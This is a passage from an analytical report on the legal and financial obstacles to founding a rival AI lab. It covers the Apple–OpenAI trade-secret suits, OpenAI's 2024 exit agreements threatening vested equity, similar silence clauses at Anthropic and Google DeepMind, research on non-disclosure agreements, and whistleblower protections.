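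OpenAI then voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case runs (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). Apple now says OpenAI has "already been ordered" to stop using its information (quoted in Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). Such an agreement or order would not establish that OpenAI ever used Apple's information.

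OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November 2026. It accuses Apple of rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and learning about OpenAI's unreleased devices from him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI also says that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, makes it hard to separate work from personal data when they leave, and then monitors them. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. Apple denies using OpenAI's information and calls the countersuit a distraction. Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027, according to Sellers' *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (2026).

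### Suits against new companies

None of these suits sets an AI lab against a spin-off lab that its own former staff founded. The closest parallels come from neighbouring industries:

- **Self-driving cars:** WeRide sued its former chief executive, its former head of hardware and their new company, AllRide, over stolen source code. AllRide had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed these independently in that time. Davila granted an injunction in 2019, in the same ruling that voided WeRide's clause against recruiting colleagues. He later entered judgment against AllRide as a penalty for destroying evidence.
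- **Chips:** Apple sued the start-up Rivos in 2022 over chip designs and settled in 2024, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).
- **Freight software:** Flexport sued Freightmate AI, which former Flexport employees had founded, in 2025.

The founders of a spin-off lab will probably progress faster than outsiders because they know which approaches work. Their old employer could use WeRide's argument to present that speed as evidence of theft. The lab can respond with dated records of its own experiments. Tishler notes that the argument is weaker in AI, because the whole industry releases new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft.

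Former employers may also wait until a start-up is worth suing. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving project in 2016 and founded Otto, which Uber bought that year. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, sued in 2017. Apple sued io Products only after OpenAI had bought it. A founder who hears nothing from the old lab in the first year may therefore still be sued, and a company that wants to buy the new lab has to consider the same risk.

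### What a suit costs a new lab

In the inequality M + C > E + D + L, a possible lawsuit raises L, the expected legal cost. It can also raise D, because an injunction may delay the new lab's work. In an invented example, a case costs $6 million in legal fees before trial. That is 15% of the money of a lab that has raised $40 million, but 0.3% for a lab with $2 billion. Even if both labs are innocent, the first has a much stronger reason to settle.

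Legal fees are only part of the burden of a trade-secret suit. OpenAI agreed to collect full forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). Fourteen people are a tiny fraction of OpenAI's staff, but they would be most of a 20-person lab. An injunction against OpenAI's hardware products also would not affect ChatGPT, whereas a new lab may have only one product.

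Investors can avoid these problems by waiting. Apple's case against OpenAI will take a year to reach trial, and its dispute with Rivos lasted almost two years. In that time, a new lab may need to raise money again without being able to tell investors whether it can keep using its own code. Rivos announced more than $250 million in new funding in April 2024, about two months after it settled with Apple. The timing is consistent with investors having held back, but one company's fundraising can't establish that they did.

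An established company can countersue more easily than a new lab can. OpenAI has the money to do so, and some of its employees had moved to Apple and might have taken secrets with them. A new lab usually has no former employees at the company suing it. But suing is also risky for the old employer. According to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating* (2026), the case could force both companies to reveal how they recruit, develop hardware and protect confidential information. A frontier lab might not want its former safety researchers' lawyers to read its internal messages.

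Founders can reduce the risk with little effort if they start early. They can return every device, ask the old lab to close their accounts, and tell recruits in writing to bring nothing with them. They should write their training code from scratch and keep records of how they did it. Deleting old files just before a lawsuit can look like destroying evidence, so someone who finds the old lab's files on a personal laptop should ask a lawyer before touching them.

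These precautions cost less than a lawsuit, but they take founders' time, may slow hiring, and can't prevent a suit. In August 2026, Apple said OpenAI had already agreed to stop using its information and to preserve evidence, according to 9to5Mac. Apple still sought an injunction because the two sides couldn't agree on searches and forensic inspections.

### Do void non-competes lead to more lawsuits?

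OpenAI argues that Apple is using trade-secret law to discourage people from leaving. It similarly called xAI's request for a pause an attempt to "bully" former employees. Companies in California may sue over secrets partly because they can't enforce non-competes. An employer with an enforceable non-compete can rely on that clause without proving that anyone took anything.

The recent AI cases cannot establish this, however. Most American frontier labs are in California, so most suits over their staff would be filed there whatever the law on non-competes. People also change jobs more often where non-competes don't restrict them. If 1,000 people leave for competitors in one state and 600 in another, and 1% of departures lead to a lawsuit in both, the first state has ten suits and the second six, even though employers are equally quick to sue. The sums at stake in AI have grown enormously,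 which gives employers more reason to sue in any state.

Evidence from other industries gives the claim little support. Johnson and colleagues found that reliance on trade secrets barely changed, but this is only indirect evidence because a company can rely on secrecy without suing anyone. A better test would count suits per departure before and after a state changed its non-compete rules. Employers in states that enforce non-competes also often sue over both the non-compete and trade secrets in the same case.

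Even if voiding non-competes leads to more trade-secret suits, some of those suits are justified. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, though he received a presidential pardon before serving it. Without a remedy against theft, labs would have even more reason to keep details of their work from their own staff. Stolen model weights could also end up with people who remove the model's safeguards.

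Unlike a non-compete, a court order to return stolen files lets a founder compete while still protecting the old lab. The harm to honest founders comes mainly from suits with little evidence. Judges can order an employer that sues in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees, but bad faith is hard to prove, and a small lab may run out of money before it can do so.

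## What did OpenAI's exit documents threaten, and what changed in 2024?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The exit documents did not bar them from founding a competitor. Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in two reports for the news site Vox. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI withdrew the threat and released most former staff from the promise.

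### How a release of claims became a promise of silence

OpenAI's staff held their profit participation units through a holding company. The holding company's units corresponded to units in a second company, Aestas. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023) governed what happened to those units when someone left.

Departing employees had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims", a promise not to sue over anything that had happened up to their departure. If they didn't sign, they lost all their units, including vested ones, and had to return any profits received on them since leaving. Employers often ask for such a release, but they usually offer severance pay in exchange, while OpenAI offered only the units people had already earned.

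The agreement required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could choose the terms, and it added many. The version that OpenAI (2024) sent to one departing employee has 25 paragraphs. Paragraph 14 forbids disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, directors or equity holders, if they are "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It has no end date and no exception for true statements. Paragraph 11 entitles OpenAI to take back the equity and recover its legal fees if it can establish a breach.

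Paragraph 10 made the terms secret "now and forever". Employees could discuss them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people told anyone else. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. Read literally, the paragraph covers only the agreement's terms, not its existence, but anyone who explained that they had promised not to criticise OpenAI would have revealed the most important term.

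The release did let people give information to government agencies, obey court orders and use their rights under federal labour law. None of these exceptions clearly covered a researcher who wanted to tell a newspaper that OpenAI was neglecting safety.

The holding-company agreement gave employees 60 days to sign the release, but the release became void if they didn't sign it within seven. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the document required a signature within seven days, according to Piper's second report for Vox. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

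### Control over who could sell

Owners of units in a private company can't sell them on a stock exchange. The Aestas agreement also barred members from transferring units without the company's consent, and its first page warned that the company might never make a profit. A tender offer was therefore the only realistic way for most people to turn their units into money. OpenAI decided when to hold one, who could take part and how much they could sell.

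One former employee refused to sign the first release and found a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then changed its approach and warned him in new papers that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own his units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had not clawed anything back, but he might never be able to sell them.

Former staff had less access to share sales than current staff, even if they signed the exit documents. In at least two tender offers, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to CNBC (2024). They also typically sold months later. CNBC reported that OpenAI had held three rounds between mid-2021 and March 2024, or about one a year. At that pace, a former employee with $8 million in vested units would have needed about four years to sell them, while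 a current employee could have sold them all in one round.

OpenAI thus had several ways to reduce what former employees got from vested units. It gave up most of them in 2024:

| What OpenAI could do | Where the power came from | What OpenAI promised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release | Aestas agreement | May: never to cancel vested units |
| Cancel the vested units of members it removed for certain reasons, such as harm to its interests | Aestas agreement | May: the same promise |
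| Take back equity from someone who criticised it after signing | The release | May: to free most former staff from the non-disparagement clause |
| Buy out a former employee at "fair market value" at any time | Aestas agreement | June: not to enforce this power |
| Exclude people from tender offers | Aestas agreement | June: to let current and former staff take part equally |

OpenAI's power to buy people out could have made former employees miss later gains, even though the company would have had to pay them a fair price. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in mid-2024 and at $500 billion by October 2025.

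### Why most people signed

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit documents. He had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders and their ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly, and he wanted to remain free to criticise them. He expected to lose all his vested units, which were worth about $1.7 million, or by his estimate roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

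Vox found that most former employees signed under pressure. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, later said he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity.

Departing employees had good reason to sign, even if they doubted that OpenAI would carry out its threats. Consider a hypothetical engineer who is leaving with $2 million in vested units. She sees a 10% chance that OpenAI will cancel them if she doesn't sign, and a 30% chance that it will instead exclude her from tender offers, which would halve the units' value to her. Refusing would cost her $500,000 on average ($200,000 from possible cancellation and $300,000 from possible exclusion). Signing would restrict her only if she wanted to criticise OpenAI, which most engineers don't plan to do.

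OpenAI also controlled the units, so it could have cancelled them without going to court, whereas an employer that wants to stop someone from competing has to ask a court for an order. The employee would then have had to bring a claim. Anyone who had signed the release would have had to bring it in private arbitration, pay half the cost of the arbitration, and cover OpenAI's legal fees if they lost.

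Secrecy made the threat stronger. Former employees who had signed couldn't warn colleagues about the terms, so each departing employee came to them unprepared, with a week to decide whether to sign. They also couldn't easily find out that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested units, and knowing that would have made refusing look less risky.

The threat did OpenAI almost no harm as long as people signed. Carrying it out would probably have started a public fight and alarmed current employees, who were counting on their own equity, so OpenAI had a strong reason not to do it. But a departing employee with most of their savings at stake could hardly rely on that. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that OpenAI's commercial prospects meant staff equity would be worth millions.

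OpenAI changed its policy before Kokotajlo's 60 days ran out, and its new promise covered people who had not signed, so his case doesn't show what OpenAI would otherwise have done.

### The week of the reversal

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in mid-May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who led the company's work on controlling superhuman AI with him. People speculated about their reasons, but former employees said very little. Piper offered an explanation for this silence in her first report, on 17 May. She had seen the exit agreement and reported that people who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

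Altman responded on X on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

On Wednesday 22 May, Piper published the documents, which bore executives' signatures. Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

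On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", which freed a majority of them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company said it would no longer enforce their promises not to solicit its staff.

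The exception for mutual clauses is defensible, because OpenAI had also promised not to disparage those employees, and releasing only the employees would have been one-sided. But the exception may have kept some of the best-informed critics silent, since people who negotiate their exit are the most likely to get a mutual clause and tend to be senior.

Outsiders had trouble checking who was free to speak, because anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon after the message, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. It drew on a method internet companies had used against secret government orders, in which a company posts a statement that it has never received such an order and deletes the statement if that changes. Former employees could similarly announce that they weren't bound by the agreement, and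 readers could draw conclusions about those who stayed quiet. Silence is weak evidence, though, because many people who leave a company don't want to discuss it publicly.

### What the signatures prove

Altman signed the Aestas agreement three times on 10 April 2023, once for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members. The agreement contains the clause that cancels the units of people who don't sign a release. This seriously undermines his apology, because he said he didn't know about a provision on cancelling equity but had signed one 13 months earlier.

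Altman's signatures do not prove that he read the clause. Chief executives sign many long agreements that lawyers have prepared, and this clause sits deep in a dense section about members who withdraw. It also mentions only a release of claims, so Altman could have read it closely without learning that OpenAI's staff were using it to obtain lifelong promises of silence. It is hard to believe that nobody ever explained the terms of his employees' equity to him, but the signatures alone can't rule that out.

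The evidence about other executives is stronger. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, signed a termination letter that set out the 60-day condition in two plain sentences. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, is named on the release that combined the non-disparagement clause with the threat to equity, and Vox reported that he signed it. Company representatives also repeated the threat in emails to people who asked for more time.

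Kwon told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the reports. He said, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." By his account, OpenAI knew about the problem for several weeks before it told former staff that their equity was safe.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, went further than the documents do by declaring that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. Futurism connects Markov's account to a company-wide meeting about the controversy. Markov was there as an employee, which makes him a better witness than an outside critic, though by 2025 he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. He could report what Altman told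 employees, but his view of what Altman knew was an inference.

Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so the verdict didn't address the exit documents. At the trial in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, which had argued among other things that Musk sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026).

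### Would the threat have held up in court?

No court ruled on the threat before OpenAI withdrew it. A former employee would have had several good arguments.

The first concerns what people had agreed to. The holding-company agreement required them to sign a release of claims, which normally means giving up the right to sue. A lifelong ban on criticism is a different kind of promise, so an employee could have offered to sign a plain release and argued that OpenAI had no right to demand more. OpenAI would have replied that the release had to be acceptable to the company in "substance" as well as form. That argument has some force, but accepting it would let a company add almost anything to a document and still call it a release.

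Employees could also have argued that the units were pay they had already earned. California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring workers to give up claims to wages they are owed until those wages are paid. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a company keep an employee's restricted stock because he had resigned before it vested, which suggests that vested stock deserves more protection. OpenAI could have replied that its units were an investment in a Delaware company, not wages. Delaware judges give great weight to the terms of such agreements. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's supreme court enforced terms under which former partners lost deferred payments if they competed.

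The release had defects under California law. Since 2022, if a non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement limits what an employee can reveal about workplace conditions, it has had to state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. OpenAI's release made an exception for sexual harassment and abuse but did not include this broader statement. Its one-week deadline was less clearly unlawful, because California requires at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and a week normally has five. But federal law requires that employees aged 40 or over get at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, which the release covered.

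Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". She was describing how companies behave more than predicting who would win in court. OpenAI probably had a fair case for cancelling the units of someone who refused to give up any legal claims, and a much weaker one against someone who objected only to the promise not to disparage the company.

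The threat to exclude people from tender offers was probably the hardest to challenge, because the agreement let OpenAI choose the participants and employees had no general right to a sale. OpenAI turned to this threat when a former employee brought in a lawyer, which fits the idea that its own lawyers saw that its first threat was weak.

### What the papers meant for founders

A founder who signed the release could start a rival lab and keep their vested units. Paragraph 11 mentions "non-competition" obligations, but the release contains none, so the word may be left over from a template. California law would have voided a non-compete anyway.

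In the inequality M + C > E + D + L, E is the equity a person loses by leaving, and C is the value they place on acting on their convictions. Employees who signed the exit documents kept their vested units, so those units did not count toward E. But signing reduced C, because someone who left over safety could no longer say so in public. Refusing to sign added the vested units to E. For Kokotajlo, that meant losing $1.7 million on top of any unvested units, which he would have lost either way.

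The release prohibited interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors, so OpenAI might have claimed a breach if a founder hired away an engineer or persuaded one of its investors to back the new lab. The part about employees would probably have been unenforceable under the reasoning of *AMN*, the California case on recruiting former colleagues, but founders would have had to risk their equity to find out.

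The holding-company agreement posed a vaguer threat. It let OpenAI remove a member if it decided in good faith that their membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel their vested units. Vox described this as a power over any employee OpenAI dismissed, but the wording is narrower. Even so, OpenAI could have tried to use it against the founder of a rival lab. The founder could have replied that OpenAI's termination letter already treated people who resigned as having withdrawn, so OpenAI could no longer remove them.

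The tender rules came closest to a penalty for competing. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offers had penalised former employees who joined competitors. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Vox in May that former employees could historically sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". Both statements can be true, because a lower limit on sales or a later sale date hurts the seller without changing the price.

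### After the reversal

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so the company's promises in May had evidently not convinced everyone that criticism was safe.

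The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The first was not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against such criticism by withholding vested equity. The second was to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and the third was to support a culture of open criticism. The fourth was not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The first principle mostly asked other companies to do what OpenAI had just promised. The fourth went much further, because it would let employees decide for themselves when the other channels had failed.

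OpenAI changed its tender rules later that month. CNBC reported that current and former employees would take part equally, and that the company said it would not enforce the clause that let it buy people out at fair market value. OpenAI changed its policy but did not amend the agreement, so former staff still had to trust the company to keep its word. By December, when the Japanese investor SoftBank was buying staff shares, Fortune noted that Anthropic's founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. If OpenAI let the heads of its closest competitor sell, it was no longer using tender offers to punish rivals.

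In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct tips, and when a tip leads to large penalties, it pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected.

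The published release clearly supports the allegation about awards. It let people contact agencies but made them give up "any monetary or other recovery" for doing so. In 2023, the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, another private company, $225,000 over separation agreements that did the same. The release supports the allegation about consent less, because it expressly allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But the complaint also covered other agreements, which may have had stricter terms.

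OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 replaced profit participation units with ordinary stock, so the old holding-company terms matter less to people who leave now. Disputes over what staff may reveal have continued. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers published a letter about their dismissals and their concerns, and Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

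The argument over the three researchers is about confidential information, not vested equity. A lawyer quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) thought whistleblower law probably didn't protect disclosures to an outside safety group. The three could attack the company in public within days of losing their jobs, unlike the people who signed OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024.

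## Do promises of silence make it harder to found a rival lab?

Promises of silence probably make it somewhat harder to found a rival lab, because they make it harder for founders to explain why they left and for dissenters to find one another. But people who can't complain may also leave sooner, and the available research doesn't measure which effect is larger for new companies.

### What founders and dissenters cannot say

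Founders have to persuade engineers to leave good jobs and investors to risk their money, and both will ask why the founders left their old lab. If they left because the lab ignored its safety team, a non-disparagement clause can forbid them to say so, even in a private meeting. OpenAI's exit papers, for instance, covered statements to any third party. An investor who gets no clear answer may suspect that the old lab fired the founder.

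Founders can still describe their own plans without criticising anyone, but a promise to test models carefully is less persuasive from someone who can't explain what went wrong at their former lab.

Confidentiality agreements often restrict founders more than non-disparagement agreements do. Suppose a researcher leaves because her lab released a model that had failed an internal safety test. Without a non-disparagement clause, she could give investors her opinion of the lab's leaders and criticise what is already public, but she still couldn't show them the test result, which is her best evidence, because it is confidential.

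Promises of silence also affect people who haven't left. Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* that companies use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to keep workers from sharing critical information "with one another and the public". Researchers often use "NDA" for both confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses.

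A split depends on dissenters knowing about each other. Ten researchers might each be willing to leave if at least four others came along. If each believes that nobody else objects, all ten stay, although all would go if they knew the truth. After a public resignation like Jacob Coxon's, everyone still at the lab knows that at least one colleague objected and whom to contact. A clause that silences people who leave keeps their colleagues from learning this.

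Close colleagues can find out in private that they share a worry, as Amodei's group did. Silence therefore probably matters most at large labs, where people with the same worry may work in different teams or countries and may never have met.

### Why silence could also speed up departures

The opposite argument draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes them stay and complain for longer. If complaining is forbidden or useless, they have less reason to stay.

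Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though lorries competed with them. He concluded that the customers who would have complained most effectively had switched to lorries, while public money protected the railways from the loss of their business. By the same logic, a lab that loses its most determined critics may become less cautious, even if those critics start a careful competitor.

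He also discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Someone who cares about what an organisation does to the public gains little by leaving quietly, since the harm continues. Such a person may want to leave and fight the organisation from outside. A lifelong ban on criticism stops them from speaking out but still allows them to build a competitor, so in some cases it could lead a would-be critic to found a rival instead.

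Whether a promise of silence pushes people to leave depends on when it applies. A promise that starts only on departure doesn't stop employees from complaining while they work at the lab, so it gives them no extra reason to leave. A rule against criticism during employment could push people out, especially if managers also ignore internal complaints.

An invented example shows how the two effects can compete. A researcher thinks that speaking up has a 30% chance of fixing a problem, and she values the fix at $10 million, so speaking up is worth $3 million to her. A new rule against criticism cuts the chance of a fix to 10%, which reduces the value of speaking up to $1 million. Staying is now worth $2 million less to her. This amounts to a higher C, the value she places on leaving for her convictions, in the inequality M + C > E + D + L.

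The same rule could make it harder to recruit for her new lab if it also applies after she leaves. If the rule lowers the lab's chance of success from 20% to 15%, and success would bring her $60 million, M falls by $3 million and she becomes less likely to leave. For a famous researcher whose chance of success falls by only one percentage point, M falls by $0.6 million, and the rule makes leaving more attractive. Silence clauses may therefore hold back unknown founders more than famous ones.

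### Testing the two predictions

A lab that dropped its silence clauses would provide a test. If the clauses had mainly prevented splits, more groups should leave afterwards, and the groups should be larger. If the clauses had mainly driven people out, resignations should fall and internal complaints should rise. Both could happen at once, with fewer people leaving overall but more of them leaving together, so staff turnover alone can't show which effect the clauses had.

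OpenAI's release of most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024 is a poor test of whether such agreements make it harder to found a rival lab. Many senior people left in the following months, but the company was changing quickly and its rivals were hiring. Staff had also just learned about the threat to their equity, which could have made them want to leave whether or not they were free to speak.

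Research on other industries shows that broad NDAs keep people quiet. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) uses millions of anonymous reviews of employers on Glassdoor to study laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work.

The earlier working paper, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, explains the method. The three states passed other workplace laws at around the same time, so simply comparing them with other states would have mixed the effects of those laws with the effects of the NDA laws. The researchers therefore compared industries where NDAs are common, such as finance, with industries where they are rarer, such as construction. They measured how the ratings gap between those industries changed after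 the NDA laws, then subtracted the change in the same gap in states without such laws.

By this estimate, ratings would fall by 0.27 stars out of five in an industry where everyone had signed an NDA. About 60% of workers in an average industry had signed one, so the average fall was about 0.16 stars (0.27 × 0.6), or 4.7% of the average rating.

The published version puts the fall at about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section of reviews on a job's disadvantages grew by about 8%, while the section on its advantages stayed the same length. Employers that already had low ratings lost the most.

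NDAs therefore seem to make bad employers look better than they are. A careless lab could benefit in the same way, because recruits would have more trouble telling it from a careful one. That would hurt a new lab whose main attraction is taking safety more seriously.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, studied press coverage under similar laws. News stories that used employees as sources became more common and more negative, as Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*.

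Some evidence also supports Hirschman's side. Advice to management in the Glassdoor reviews rose by 6% after the laws changed, and the working paper suggests that NDAs can keep companies from learning what they need to fix. A May 2026 draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues, *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, compares branches of the same company inside and outside 13 states that limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020. Branches in states with the new laws filled vacancies faster, had better working conditions and kept more of their staff.

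That would make sense if people who can complain have less need to leave. But allowing complaints may prevent fewer departures at AI labs than at other companies. A company can repair a dangerous machine or dismiss a manager who harasses staff without changing its business, but it can't so easily satisfy researchers who think it should stop training more powerful models.

The evidence on start-ups is harder to apply. Chen and colleagues followed more than 50,000 venture-backed American start-ups from 2014 to 2022. After states weakened NDAs that cover sexual harassment, start-ups there became less likely to raise new funding, hired about 8% fewer women and lost more male managers. Many of those managers moved to worse-paid jobs, which suggests that their employers had pushed them out. The study shows that limits on NDAs can harm young companies, but it doesn't measure whether founders benefit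 when they can criticise a former employer.

These laws mainly concern harassment, discrimination and other unlawful conduct. A Glassdoor reviewer is also anonymous among many employees, while colleagues could probably identify a critic from a ten-person safety team. The studies make it likely that silence clauses hide problems at AI labs too, but they are much weaker evidence about how many rival labs the clauses prevent.

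### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, though people who refused to sign had much less money at stake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements, which offer departing employees extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity.

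Anthropic had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI released most of its former staff from theirs. McCandlish said that people who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. It would still honour its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements.

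McCandlish first said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his own agreement had clearly forbidden him to mention it, and that Anthropic had since released him. McCandlish then wrote that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. The secrecy matters because people outside the company can't allow for a critic's silence if they don't know that the critic promised it.

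These agreements probably did little to prevent spin-offs, because companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, while founders tend to resign. Someone who refused to sign would lose the severance but keep the shares they had earned. The foreign employment contracts could matter more, because they applied to people who later resigned to start a company.

Anthropic's promise not to enforce the agreements was also limited to safety. It would not clearly have covered a founder who told investors that Anthropic was badly managed or had chosen the wrong research strategy. In Klepper and Thompson's model, spin-offs result from that kind of disagreement.

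### Google DeepMind's lifelong ban

The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that some DeepMind employees in London had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. The report drew on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). These sources establish that the clause exists, but not how many people have signed it.

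*Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that staff had started checking their contracts after two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, had also told the BBC she opposed that work. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees then joined a discussion of the clause. In this case, a promise of silence helped people with similar complaints find one another.

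Google replied that it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Existing contracts still contain the old wording. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." It also quotes an anonymous employee who thought an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people".

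The employee's complaint is reasonable. Google could write to everyone affected and release them, as OpenAI did. A statement to a newspaper takes less effort and is easier to reverse. It also doesn't clearly cover current employees, whom Google can discipline or dismiss without suing.

Unlike OpenAI's exit papers, DeepMind's clause is something people agreed to when they took the job, so a researcher can't avoid it by refusing to sign on the last day. But the published accounts don't describe any threat to vested shares. To enforce the clause, Google would have to sue and show that the criticism had caused it a loss, or ask a judge to stop the person from speaking.

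English judges sometimes enforce promises of silence. In *ABC v Telegraph* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations that five employees had agreed to keep confidential. But those employees had settled disputes, received money and taken independent legal advice. Google would find it harder to enforce a lifelong promise it had required as a condition of employment. The Human Rights Act also makes it difficult to silence someone before trial, because the company must usually show that it is likely to win.

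Google's change for new hires could be a better test than OpenAI's reversal was. Researchers could compare how often staff who joined the London office shortly before and after the change criticised the company, resigned or founded something. They would need several years of data, since recent hires rarely leave to start a lab. DeepMind's non-competes, which also delay founders, would have to be the same for both groups.

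### What the law protects

Several laws limit promises of silence. They differ in what people may reveal and to whom.

| Law | What people may reveal | To whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Silenced No More Act | Conduct at work that they reasonably believe is unlawful | Anyone | Dangers that break no law |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people at the company | Most staff, smaller dangers, and any statement to the press or investors |
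| US securities law | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Risks about which nobody has misled investors |
| US labour law | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions and the public | Managers, and criticism that has nothing to do with working conditions |
| The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Legal violations and substantial, specific dangers to the public | Government bodies, Congress and certain people at the company | Not yet law; the press and investors |
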